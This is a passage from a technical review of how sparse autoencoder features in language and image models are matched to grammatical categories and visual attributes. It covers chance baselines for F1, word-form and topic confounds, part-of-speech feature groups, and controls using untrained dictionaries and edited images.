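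With 20 category tokens in 10,000, a feature overlaps the category by chance on an average of 0.04 tokens. About 91 features overlap it on two tokens, and about one does on three or more. The best F1 is therefore 0.10 with probability 37% and nearly always 0.15 otherwise. These values are 50 and 75 times the average F1, but few researchers would report either as a match.

With 1,000 category tokens, the average overlap is 100 and the standard deviation is 9. The best of 130,246 features has an overlap of about 142, or an F1 of 0.14. Here the noise is close to a bell curve, and for a category with base rate *p* the bound gives a simple rule:

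$$\text{chance maximum}\;\lesssim\; p+(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{N}}$$

Quadrupling the amount of text halves the excess over the base rate. For the Matthews correlation coefficient, the corresponding limit is √(2 ln *m*/*N*), about 0.05 for 10,000 tokens. The rule fails for rare categories because most overlaps are zero and the few nonzero ones are far from the average. In the 500-token sample, it gives 0.22, far below the true value.

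The training portion of the treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used has 177,410 tokens, including 14,307 determiners and 281 symbols, the rarest tag. By the same calculation, chance alone gives a maximum F1 of about 0.09 for determiners and 0.02 for symbols, so sampling luck can't explain an F1 of 0.6 for determiners in a full treebank. Sampling luck is a serious problem, though, for small hand-labelled samples and for very rare categories, such as an unusual dependency relation in a short test set.

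Real features differ in how many tokens they are on for, and this changes the chance maximum. In the 500-token sample, features that are on for only two tokens do especially well by luck. If all 130,246 features were like that, about ten would have both tokens in the category, with an F1 of 0.57. For the common category, features that are on very often score higher by chance. A feature that is on for a random half of the 10,000 tokens has an average F1 of 0.17, higher than the 0.14 in the table. A realistic chance maximum must therefore be calculated from random features with the same frequencies as the real ones.

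Rare labels can make other scores unreliable too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) matched SAE features to particular tokens by how much more common the token was when the feature was on than overall. If a feature catches every occurrence of a token, this ratio equals the corpus size divided by the number of times the feature is on, so a token that occurs 3 times can score as high as one that occurs 300 times. In an early run, the top tokens for the twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times, and the researchers then required at least 60 occurrences.

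### Real features that happen to overlap with the category

Unlike the features considered so far, features in a trained dictionary are related to the text. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that they often correspond to specific tokens, grammatical structures or semantic patterns. A feature for a word, position or topic can overlap with a grammatical category without tracking it.

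The simplest example is the feature for "the", which was on for 500 of the 1,000 determiners in the invented corpus and for nothing else, so its F1 was 0.67. The next table keeps those proportions and changes only the size of the corpus.

| Tokens in corpus | Determiners | Chance maximum | F1 of the feature for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
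| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

More text lowers the chance maximum towards the base rate but doesn't change the score for "the". That score is correct, since the feature does find half the determiners without a false alarm. But it doesn't show that the dictionary represents determiners as a class, because a model that treated "the" as an isolated word, unconnected to "a" or "this", could have exactly the same feature. This is the word-form confound, a match that arises because a feature tracks particular words that belong to the category.

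Its size depends on how the category's tokens are spread over words. A feature that is on for every occurrence of one word, and for nothing else, has a precision of 1 if that word always belongs to the category. If the word makes up a share *w* of the category, recall is *w* and

$$F_1=\frac{2w}{1+w}$$

A feature that fires on every occurrence of one word and on nothing else has an F1 of 0.67 if that word makes up half of the category, but only 0.02 if it is a noun that makes up 1% of all nouns. A high score for determiners could therefore come from a feature that detects a single common word, while a feature with a high score for nouns must respond to many different words.

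Bondielli and colleagues saw signs of this confound in simple sentences they built. Where the determiner was always "the", the same share of determiner-related features was active in every sentence. The share varied only in sentences that alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner. They point out that a few features for individual words can cover a category that has a handful of forms, without any abstraction at the category level.

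Position can have the same effect. Many of the researchers' sentences began with "I", as in "I see the dog", and some features that seemed to respond to pronouns were responding to the first token. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, the activations moved from "I" to the number. On sentences like "I see the dog", a feature that activates on every first token and nothing else would have a perfect F1 for pronouns. Adding more sentences of this form would not lower the score, but adding sentences that begin with other words would. Topic can also have this effect. If most of the numerals in a corpus come from recipes, a recipe feature can look like a numeral feature until the researcher scores it on other text.

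*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates these kinds of error in interpretability research. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random, correlating many components of its activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations pass the usual test for significance. The paper treats this as the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. Such a correction does not help when the measured quantity is real but is not the one the claim is about, as when a feature for "the" is offered as evidence of a determiner feature.

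### The effective number of features and tokens

The calculations above assume that features are independent of each other and that tokens are too. Neither assumption is quite true, and the resulting errors shift the estimate of the best score expected by chance in opposite directions.

Correlated features reduce the number of tries. If labels are random, the overlaps of two features with the category are exactly as correlated as the features' on/off values, so two identical features amount to one. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) works out the case in which all pairs of variables have the same correlation *c*. Each variable, with variance 1, is then the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

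$$Z_i=\sqrt{c}\,\xi_0+\sqrt{1-c}\,\xi_i$$

The shared part $\xi_0$ moves all the scores up or down together and averages zero, so only the individual parts raise the expected maximum. This multiplies the expected maximum by √(1−*c*). At a correlation of *c* = 0.5, the expected maximum of 130,246 features falls from 4.45 to 3.15 standard deviations, about what 700 independent features would give. SAE features are usually inactive, and most pairs are probably much less correlated than this, so the real reduction should be smaller.

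Dead features, which are never on, also can't be the best match. Bondielli and colleagues had only 826 of them among 131,072 features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* analyzed only features that were on neither too rarely nor too often, which left between 20% and 61% of the features in its four smaller SAEs. Some live features are on too rarely to score well. A feature that is on for *K* tokens, with *K* below *P*, has an F1 of at most 2*K*/(*P*+*K*). For a category of 1,000 tokens, a feature must be on for at least 76 tokens to reach 0.14, and many features in a sparse dictionary are rarer than that. The effective number of features is therefore lower for common categories than for rare ones.

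When tokens cluster in documents, the effective corpus size is smaller and the chance maximum is higher. If the 10,000 tokens divide into 2,500 blocks of four, the category with 20 tokens could fill five whole blocks. If each random feature is also active on five whole blocks, the calculation has 2,500 units with *P* = *K* = 5. On average, about four features then overlap the category in two or more blocks, and the best F1 is at least 0.40 with a probability of 98%. Without clustering, the best F1 was 0.10 or 0.15 for the same number of tokens.

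In real text, occurrences of a token can cluster. *Null Controls* examined the 150 features with the strongest matches in each of its four SAEs. For 118 of these 600 features, the matching token was "send", from the end of the name "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the part of the corpus used for matching, always in the same article, and never in the part set aside for later tests. These occurrences were closer to one observation than to 140, and the features that matched them should not be counted as separate discoveries.

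Each additional choice the researcher makes by looking at the score adds tries. 130,246 features would produce about 1.2 million scores with the nine thresholds per feature that Appapogu and colleagues use. Neighbouring thresholds mark many of the same tokens, so the effective number of tries is lower. Searching all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, with an equally large dictionary at each, multiplies the number of features by 32. Searching more SAEs for the same layer also adds tries, because identically trained SAEs learn different features, according to evidence from Paulo and Belrose cited in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026).

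The effect of these extra tries depends on the category. For the common category in 10,000 tokens, searching 32 layers instead of one raises the best F1 produced by chance by less than 0.01. For the category with five tokens in 500, it raises the average number of random features that reach an F1 of 0.6 from about 0.6 to 20.

Researchers can also measure the chance maximum by shuffling the labels, without estimating an effective number of features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looked for the feature whose mean activation differed most between two groups of inputs, then shuffled the group labels 200 times and repeated the search each time. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels. With shuffled labels it averaged 1.43 and was never close to 31.55. Because shuffling leaves the features unchanged, correlated and dead features affect the shuffled maximum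 just as they affect the real one. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and particular words or topics, so although the gap rules out sampling luck, it could still come from a word-form or topic confound.

### Why larger dictionaries score higher

Adding features to a dictionary can never lower its best-match score, even if the new features are random. If all the features were random, a dictionary of 512 would have about a 0.25% chance of reaching an F1 of 0.6 or more for the category with five tokens in 500, and a dictionary of 131,072 would have a 47% chance. For the category with 1,000 tokens in 10,000, the same increase in size would raise the best F1 produced by chance only from about 0.13 to 0.14. Best-match scores also rise with size in untrained SAEs, as Klotz and colleagues found for image models.

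A larger trained dictionary can also have features for more words and topics. Suppose the best determiner feature in a small dictionary is a vague one for short function words, with an F1 of 0.48. If a larger dictionary adds a feature for "the", the best-match score rises to 0.67. This increase would persist on any amount of new text, although neither dictionary has a feature for determiners as a class.

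The score can also fall with a larger SAE, because SAEs of different sizes are trained separately and the larger one may not contain the smaller one's features. If a small SAE has a general determiner feature with an F1 of 0.76 and the larger one splits it into separate features for "the", "a" and "this", the score drops to 0.67. The larger SAE may still detect determiners just as well when its features are taken together.

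## Studies that score features on tagged text

Bondielli and colleagues measured how many SAE features it takes to cover each part of speech in a treebank. The number ranges from 4 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" to about 80 for adjectives, which is evidence against a dictionary with one feature per tag. They did not publish a best-match score for any tag. The studies that do score single features use few tags, other measures, or sentences written for the purpose.

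### How many features a part of speech needs

The study used the English GUM treebank, which has 14,353 sentences from academic writing, blogs, news, legal texts and other genres. It ran the sentences through Llama-3-8B and converted the activations at layer 30, near the output, into SAE features. It then assigned each word the features that were active at its first token.

For each of the 17 tags they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a word has the tag. The probe multiplies each feature's activation by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability:

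$$\Pr(\text{tag } c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_i \beta_i f_i)}}$$

A positive weight $\beta_i$ means that feature *i* counts as evidence for the tag. Training included an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The noun probe still kept 10,043 features, and the coordinating-conjunction probe kept 645.

To find a smaller group, they sorted each tag's features by positive weight, largest first, and went down the list until 95% of the tag's tokens had at least one listed feature on. In symbols, if $\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)$ is the share of tokens tagged *c* on which at least one of the top *k* features is on, the size of the group is

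$$k^*_c=\min\{k:\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)\ge 0.95\}$$

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 determiners. The first feature on the list activates on 500 instances of "the", the second on 230 instances of "a" and "an", the third on 90 instances of "this", and the fourth on 130 other determiners. Adding each feature in turn raises coverage from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.95, so the group has four features.

| Tag | Features with nonzero weight | Features for 95% coverage | Recall of the group on the test split |
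|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Punctuation | 2,129 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 | 0.98 |
| Preposition | 6,511 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 | 0.97 |
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 0.95 |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 | 0.96 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 0.94 |

The group sizes follow from the percentages that Bondielli and colleagues publish. They chose the groups on the training split, and recall stayed close to 95% on the test split, so the groups don't depend on peculiarities of the training sentences. The exceptions are rare tags, with recall falling to 89% for symbols and 73% for X, the tag for words that fit no other category.

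A group of 34 features covers 95% of the 29,289 noun tokens, so each feature adds 2.8% on average. Few nouns are that common, so most of these features must respond to many different words. The 11 determiner features, by contrast, could each track one or two word forms and still cover nearly all determiners.

The size of a group also depends on the layer. Nouns needed 12 features at layer 2, 38 at layer 15 and 34 at layer 30, while prepositions needed 71, 35 and 16. The total for all 17 groups changed little, from 530 to 501 to 498.

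### What the groups can predict

About 12% of the 498 features at layer 30 belong to the groups of two or more tags. Bondielli and colleagues trained a single classifier on the 498 features to choose among all 17 tags. They report an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the tags' F1 scores) of 0.81 for training on one split and testing on the other. However, their breakdown by tag, which has the same two averages, covers 177,410 tokens, or 70% of the treebank. That is too many for the test split, so the figures may describe the training data. Cross-validation within the training split, which scores the classifier only on sentences it was not trained on, gave an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

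Replacing all 498 features with random ones lowered accuracy to 0.23 and macro-F1 to 0.16. With half of the original features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.60. The selected features clearly carry information about the tags, but random features are a weak baseline. Most features in a large dictionary are off on nearly every word, so a random set gives the classifier little information, and always answering "noun" would already give an accuracy of 0.17. Random features that are on as often as the selected ones would be a stronger baseline.

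The F1 for each tag ranged from 0.96 for punctuation and coordinating conjunctions to 0.52 for interjections and 0.24 for X. Interjections, which made up only 1% of the words, had a recall of 0.89 but a precision of 0.36. These scores are for a weighted combination of 498 features, so they give little indication of how well any single feature would score.

A stricter test drops the weights and predicts a tag whenever any feature in its group is on. Bondielli and colleagues applied this rule to short sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "There is a dog" and "I walk", with and without an added adjective or adverb. Average recall was 0.94, but precision was 0.19 and F1 was 0.32.

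Low precision is a natural result of the way they built the groups. Coverage rewards a group for every word of its tag that it reaches and costs it nothing for words of other tags. Suppose each of the 34 noun features is on for 2% of the words that are not nouns, independently of the others. At least one is then on for

$$1-0.98^{34}=50\%$$

of those words. With only four features the share would be 8%. The built sentences also repeat a few patterns, so a feature that responds to the first word of a sentence makes the same mistake in every one of them.

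On the test split of the treebank, they measured how often each tag's group is on for words of every other tag. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of words tagged *c* on which at least one feature in the group for $c'$ is on. They define the distinctiveness of a tag as

$$D(c)=\frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'}M_{c,c'}}$$

The score averaged 0.27 over the tags, compared with 1/17, or 0.06, if all 17 groups were on equally often. The formula holds the word's tag fixed and adds up the groups, so a value of 1 for determiners would mean that no other group is on when the word is a determiner. Bondielli and colleagues interpret a value of 1 as a group that is on only for its own tag, but the determiner group could still be on for many nouns.

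Dividing $M_{c,c}$ by $D(c)$ gives the average number of active groups per word. It is 2.8 for determiners and nouns, 4.3 for pronouns and 9.9 for interjections. If the test split has the same mix of tags as the training split, the average over all words is about 3.3. The right group is nearly always among them, which implies a precision of about 0.29 on ordinary text. This is better than the 0.19 on the built sentences, but most of a word's active groups belong to the wrong tags.

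The errors partly reflect overlap between grammatical categories. Features for adjectives often activate on nouns, which can also modify nouns, and features for subordinating conjunctions overlap with those for prepositions, because words such as "after" and "since" can be either. Nouns and verbs with the same form, such as "drink", also share features.

### Word classes or words

A probe could score well by recognising individual words and remembering each one's usual tag. To test this, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word form a random tag, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the probe again. A probe that relied only on memorised words would do as well on the random tags as on the real ones. It reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro-F1 of 0.42, against 0.88 and 0.78 with real tags. (Their text gives the second macro-F1 as 0.97, but their table has 0.78, and only 0.78 fits the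 gap of 34 to 37 points that they quote.)

They conclude that word identity plays a minor role. The gap shows that the probe does more than memorise, since random tags prevent it from applying what it learned about one word to another, but it doesn't show that the features represent how a word is used in its sentence. In the same study, a probe on the model's layer-0 embeddings, which depend only on the token, also scored 0.88 and 0.78. Embeddings of similar words tend to be similar, so a probe can learn from "dog" that "cat" is probably a noun without using the rest of the sentence.

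The features at layer 30 therefore predict tags no better than the isolated word does. The raw activations at layer 30 did somewhat better, with 0.92 and 0.84, so they contain some information that the probe on SAE features does not recover. Testing words with several possible tags would distinguish the two explanations. "That" can be a determiner, a pronoun or a subordinating conjunction, so a feature active only when it is a determiner could not simply be detecting the word.

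Tags for closed classes, which have a small and fixed stock of words, such as determiners and conjunctions, needed fewer features and usually had higher recall. Because of the word-form confound, Bondielli and colleagues don't take this as a sign of a more abstract representation. They read the order of the tags mainly as a measure of how many different words each one contains.

### What the counts imply about single features

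The counts of features look like direct evidence against a one-to-one match between tags and features, and the authors present them that way. They are weaker evidence than they seem. The smallest group has four features, so the feature with the highest weight never reached 95% recall for its tag. But a feature with perfect precision and a recall just under 0.95 would still have an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times 0.95}{1+0.95}=0.97$$

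A best-match search would score one feature in the group as an almost perfect detector. The other features might each detect a few words that it missed.

The ranking could also place a good match too low. The size of a weight depends partly on the scale of the feature's activations, since a feature with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. When several features activate on nearly the same words, an L1 penalty tends to put most of the weight on a few of them, which may not include the one with the best F1.

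With that caution, the weights suggest where a good single match is most likely. The determiner probe had one feature with a weight of about 5.5, and the coordinating-conjunction probe had one of about 4.3, both far above the other features in their lists. Punctuation also had one dominant feature. Among the open classes, only verbs clearly did, with a weight of 2.2. The largest weights for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns were all about 0.8 or less, and no feature stood out. A best-match table for this dictionary would therefore probably show high scores for determiners and conjunctions and lower ones for adjectives, but the word-form confound is also most serious for the tags likely to score highest.

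Bondielli and colleagues have released the activations and the tags, so anyone can compute the missing table without running the language model again.

### A single best feature for seven tags

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) searched for the single feature that best classified each of seven part-of-speech tags. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank and recorded activations at the last token of each word at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They wanted to compare ways of training SAEs, and they present the results as graphs across training settings.

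The seven tags are the word "to", prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, determiners, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns and the possessive ending. Chanin and colleagues chose parts of speech as examples of very general concepts. But in the Penn Treebank, the tag TO applies to a single word, so a feature for "to" matches it perfectly by definition. The possessive ending has only two written forms. Only plural nouns form an open class, so a dictionary of word detectors could also get a high average over these tags.

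Their explanation of why SAEs learn poor features for general concepts is relevant to any best-match score. When a dictionary is too small to give every property its own feature, training can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing a correlated property into an existing feature, which they call hedging. In an artificial example, they trained an SAE with one feature on data with two properties. The second property occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the cases. The ideal feature would have pointed along the first property alone, but the learned one also pointed towards the second, about a quarter as strongly.

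Chanin and colleagues then measured hedging in SAEs for language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, training it further, and checking how much the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. Hedging was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. Larger dictionaries have a different problem, absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does.

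They tried to balance the two faults with a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations from its first 128 features alone, then from its first 512, and so on up to 32,768. The small inner sets tend to learn general concepts but are prone to hedging. The SAE did best on several tests, including the search for single best features, when each inner set was weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. Standard SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs with equal weights did worse. All of these SAEs read the same layer of the same model, so a low best-match score can reflect a training choice in the SAE, even if the model represents the category well.

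### Features that are on for much of the text

Most features are on too rarely to cover a whole part of speech, so those that are on most often are natural candidates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined features of Gemma 2 2B that are on for more than 10% of tokens. The researchers took 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a tagged collection of American English, merged its detailed tags into about 20 classes, and measured how well a word's class predicted whether each feature was on.

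Classes such as verbs, articles and prepositions predicted the features poorly. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words". This class predicted many dense features in the early layers with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8. At layer 2, for example, one feature activated on such words, and another, pointing in nearly the opposite direction, activated on proper nouns and function words like "the" and "in".

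An area of 0.8 can correspond to quite different F1 scores. The five kinds of meaningful words make up 44% of the GUM training split. If they are equally common here, a feature that is on for 44% of tokens with a precision of 0.78 has an area of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.78. A feature that is on for 20% of tokens with a precision of 0.92 has the same area, but its recall is 0.42 and its F1 is 0.57, which is below the 0.61 of a feature that is always on.

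The researchers also formed the broad class after the narrower ones had failed to predict the features well. Twenty classes can combine in about a million ways, and a search through all of them would find some that fit by chance. The risk of a chance fit is small here, because the researchers tried only a few combinations and linguists already distinguish content words from function words. Still, they adjusted the category to fit the features. The result offers no support for a separate dense feature for nouns, verbs or any other standard part of speech, except perhaps a feature at layer 3 that was on mainly for proper nouns.

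### Scores on sentences written for the test

In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) went beyond parts of speech and studied 18 phenomena from an introductory linguistics textbook, including past tense, transitive verbs, metaphor and politeness. They searched SAEs at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and reported a representative feature for each phenomenon. Their method later became known as LinguaLens.

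They used sentences written to contain the phenomenon, plus two kinds of control sentence, rather than tagged text. A minimal pair changes only the relevant part, which can produce an ungrammatical sentence, as when "I like these books" becomes "I like these book". A counterfactual sentence such as "I like this book" removes the phenomenon but stays grammatical.

Their score has two parts. The probability of sufficiency is the likelihood that introducing the phenomenon turns the feature on. The probability of necessity expresses how far the feature needs the phenomenon in order to be on, so it is high when the feature stays off in the controls. On paired sentences, these are roughly recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. Jing and colleagues combine the two into a Feature Representation Confidence (FRC) score and average over both kinds of control. Most of their published scores match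 the harmonic mean of the two parts:

$$\mathrm{FRC}\approx\frac{2\,PS\cdot PN}{PS+PN}$$

For intransitive verbs, a sufficiency of 92.5% and a necessity of 97.5% give 94.9%. (The scores for metaphor and for the suffix in words like "teacher" fit a simple average better.)

| Phenomenon | Sufficiency (%) | Necessity (%) | FRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive verb | 92.5 | 97.5 | 94.9 |
| Transitive verb | 100 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
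| Linking verb | 90.0 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Politeness | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| Metaphor | 68.8 | 100 and 88.8 | 81.6 |

The two figures for metaphor are for minimal pairs and counterfactual sentences. Eight phenomena, including past tense and word stress, scored a perfect 100%.

FRC resembles F1 in form, but it does not include precision or depend on the base rate, so the two scores differ greatly for rare phenomena. The politeness feature was active in 3.7% of the controls. If 1% of sentences in ordinary text were polite requests and the feature had the same false-alarm rate, its precision would be 0.21 and its F1 would be 0.35. The false-alarm rate in ordinary text could be higher or lower, since the controls closely resemble the polite sentences and most ordinary sentences do not.

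Scoring by sentence, like scoring by phrase, makes a hit easier because the feature can be on at any token. A carefully matched control can also make the word-form confound worse. If the polite sentences contain "please" and the controls do not, a feature for the word "please" scores 100%. Similarly, Jing and colleagues take the phonetic results as evidence that the model has learned the International Phonetic Alphabet, but a feature for the written stress mark would also score perfectly on stress.

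Chance is a less likely explanation. The percentages are consistent with about 80 sentences per phenomenon, and it is almost impossible for an unrelated feature to be on in 90% of 80 sentences and off in 95% of their controls, even with millions of features to choose from. The verb results are the most interesting for grammar, because many different verbs can be transitive. A test on a treebank could settle whether one feature separates transitive from intransitive verbs in ordinary text.

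### Singular and plural

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for features that distinguish singular from plural, as in "the dog" and "the dogs". They screened features with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random plural example has a higher activation than a random singular one, minus the probability of the reverse. Delta runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the area under the ROC curve minus 1. Their cut-off of 0.7 in either direction therefore corresponds to an area of 0.85 for a plural feature. They then ranked the remaining features by how much changing each one altered the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They did not use precision, recall or F1 to choose features.

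In Pythia-70m, a small language model, up to eight features at the embedding layer passed the tests for plural nouns. Several specialized by meaning. One was strongest on words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, faith and communication. Each could detect plural nouns with high precision, but none would have high recall. A best-match search would return the feature whose group of words was most common in the corpus.

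Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B gave a simpler result. Each had one plural feature with a clear effect in all three sets of test sentences, and at most a few weaker ones in any set. The consistent feature in each model is a good candidate for a high F1 on plural nouns. However, the sentences used a limited vocabulary, and a strong effect on the verb does not guarantee that the feature activates on most plural nouns in a corpus.

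The studies also found a difference between singular and plural that could show up in best-match scores. Nearly all the number features in the embedding layers were active on plurals, and the only one active on singulars was in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. If so, a search for a "singular noun" feature would find only a poor match, even though the model uses the distinction correctly.

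### Dependency relations and phrases

These measurements hardly cover dependency relations and phrases. Bondielli and colleagues leave dependency relations to future work, and the verb types that Jing and colleagues tested come closest to them. The part-of-speech results still allow some predictions about what a best-match search on relations would find.

Some relations nearly coincide with a tag. Universal Dependencies links a determiner to its noun by the "det" relation, so a good feature for determiners will also be a good feature for that relation. Scoring the relation would add nothing to the evidence from tags. Subjects are a better test, because the same noun can be a subject in one sentence and an object in another.

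Even there, a feature can score moderately well without any information about syntax. Nouns, proper nouns and pronouns make up 31% of the words in the GUM training split. Imagine 10,000 words with that proportion, 800 of them subjects. A feature that was on for every noun and pronoun and for nothing else would have an F1 for subjects of

$$\frac{2\times 800}{3{,}100+800}=0.41$$

A feature that fires on "I", "he", "she", "we" and "they" could score higher. If these words made up 300 of the subjects and were never used in any other role, its F1 would be 0.55. A feature that matches subjects would be interesting only if it scored well above such baselines, or if the match held for nouns alone, since English nouns have the same form as subjects and as objects.

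Llama and Gemma read from left to right, which sets another limit. At "police" in "the police officer", the model has not yet processed "officer", so a feature cannot indicate whether "police" is the subject or only modifies a later noun. The end of a phrase is hard to detect for the same reason. In "the old man with the wooden leg", nothing up to "man" shows that the noun phrase will continue. The start of a phrase is easier to detect, but a feature that only detects determiners would also find many starts.

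Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a subject relation elsewhere, in the vectors that attention heads use to move information between words. Each head compares a "query" vector at one word with "key" vectors at that word and earlier ones. A feature for the subject relation might appear in these vectors and connect the subject with the position just before the verb. In one important head, they removed each of 1,024 query features in turn. About 11.0% of these removals weakened the link between the plural subject and the verb by more than half, compared with 11.6% of removals along random directions. They suspect that SAEs are unsuited to these vectors, so the result is weak evidence against a subject feature.

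They did find a feature that depends on the subject but appears on other words. In a sentence that begins "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on the words after "birds" because the main subject is plural. A search with token labels would count these activations as false positives for "subject", since the label applies only to "birds". To find such features, researchers would have to label each word by a property of the sentence so far, such as whether its main subject is plural, rather than by the word's own grammatical relation.

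## Controls with untrained models and random dictionaries

A best-match score depends on the language model, the SAE and the text, and a high score could come from any of them. To measure each one's contribution, researchers replace it with something random and repeat the search. If the best determiner feature scores 0.76 in a trained dictionary and 0.70 in an untrained one, training the SAE added little to the score. Shuffling the labels can't substitute for this test, because it only measures how high a score could be by chance.

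### What each control removes

| Control | What is random | What can still produce a match |
|---|---|---|
| Random activations | Each feature's on/off values | Sampling luck and the base rate |
| Untrained SAE or random dictionary | The directions of the features | Anything in the trained model's activations, including grammar |
| Raw neurons | Nothing | The same information, along the model's own axes |
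| Trained SAE on a model with random weights | The model's weights | Word identity and position |
| One random label per word | The category | Features for individual words |

An untrained SAE and a random dictionary are nearly the same control. Both project the model's activations onto random directions, usually keeping only the largest values on each token so that as many features are active as in the trained SAE. The language model is still trained, so a random direction can carry grammatical information. Scoring raw neurons tests whether the SAE improves on the model's own neurons. A model with random weights has learned no grammar, but it receives the same words as input, so an SAE trained on its activations could still have a feature for "the".

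### An untrained baseline for image features

Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE to correct best-match scores. They worked with two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, each of which turns a picture into one vector. The pictures came from CUB, a set of bird images with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs.

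Their one-to-one rule is the ordinary best-match score. They also developed a rule for groups of features, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all examples in the category.
2. Find the feature that best matches the examples on the list. The recommended measure is F0.5, which penalizes false alarms more than misses.
3. Add the feature if this raises the group's F1, counting the group as on wherever any member is on. Otherwise stop.
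4. Cross off the examples that the new feature covers, and return to step 2 until the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

Applied to the invented corpus with 1,000 determiners, the rule could build this group:

| Feature added | Tokens on, whole group | Determiners among them | F1 of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 500 | 500 | 0.67 |
| "a" and "an" | 730 | 730 | 0.84 |
| "this" | 850 | 820 | 0.89 |

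The rule never adds the feature for short function words to the group. That feature covers 960 determiners but has many false alarms, and once "the" is off the list, its activations on "the" also count as false alarms. This is how the rule avoids redundant features. But the group reaches 0.89 with three word detectors, so a high group score is no less vulnerable to the word-form confound than a single-feature score.

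The group rule scored higher than the one-to-one rule for all four SAE types, but some of that gain is automatic. By the half-of-F1 rule, adding a feature to a group with an F1 of 0.20 raises the score whenever more than 10% of the newly covered examples belong to the category, and even a nearly random feature can meet that threshold. Group scores therefore need a baseline from the same group search.

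Because the scores of an untrained TopK SAE rose with dictionary size under both rules, Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} F_1^{\text{trained}}(c)\;-\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} F_1^{\text{untrained}}(c)$$

Here $F_1(c)$ is the score of the best feature or group for category $c$. After the correction, larger dictionaries no longer always scored higher. For birds and CLIP, the Matryoshka SAE peaked at 256 features, BatchTopK at 512 and TopK at 2,048. JumpReLU's group-rule score kept rising up to 4,096 features, while its one-to-one score slowly fell.

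### Editing one attribute at a time

Topic can produce misleading matches in images too. In one TopK SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the best match for "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a picture, for example turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one or removing an umbrella. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

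Their Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features turn on and off with the attribute. For removed objects, it reduces to

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \text{share of originals with a match on} \;-\; \text{share of edited images with a match on}$$

The first share is recall on these pictures, and the second is the false-alarm rate on almost identical pictures without the object. A tennis feature that stays active when the ball is removed adds nothing to the score. For birds, each edit replaces one attribute with another, so the score adds the gain for the new attribute to the loss for the old one.

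Untrained SAEs and random activations scored near zero. Among trained SAEs, TAPAScore and F1 sometimes moved in opposite directions. With CLIP and birds, the corrected F1 of TopK SAEs rose up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. With CLIP and scenes, F1 rose and levelled off at 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and at 4,096 features it also fell for JumpReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs improved up to 2,048 features under the recommended group rule. The declines were milder with DINOv2.

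Across SAE types and sizes, the one-to-one score correlated negatively with TAPAScore on the scenes, so choosing by the one-to-one score would have tended to favour dictionaries that did worse on edited pictures. The correlation was positive on birds.

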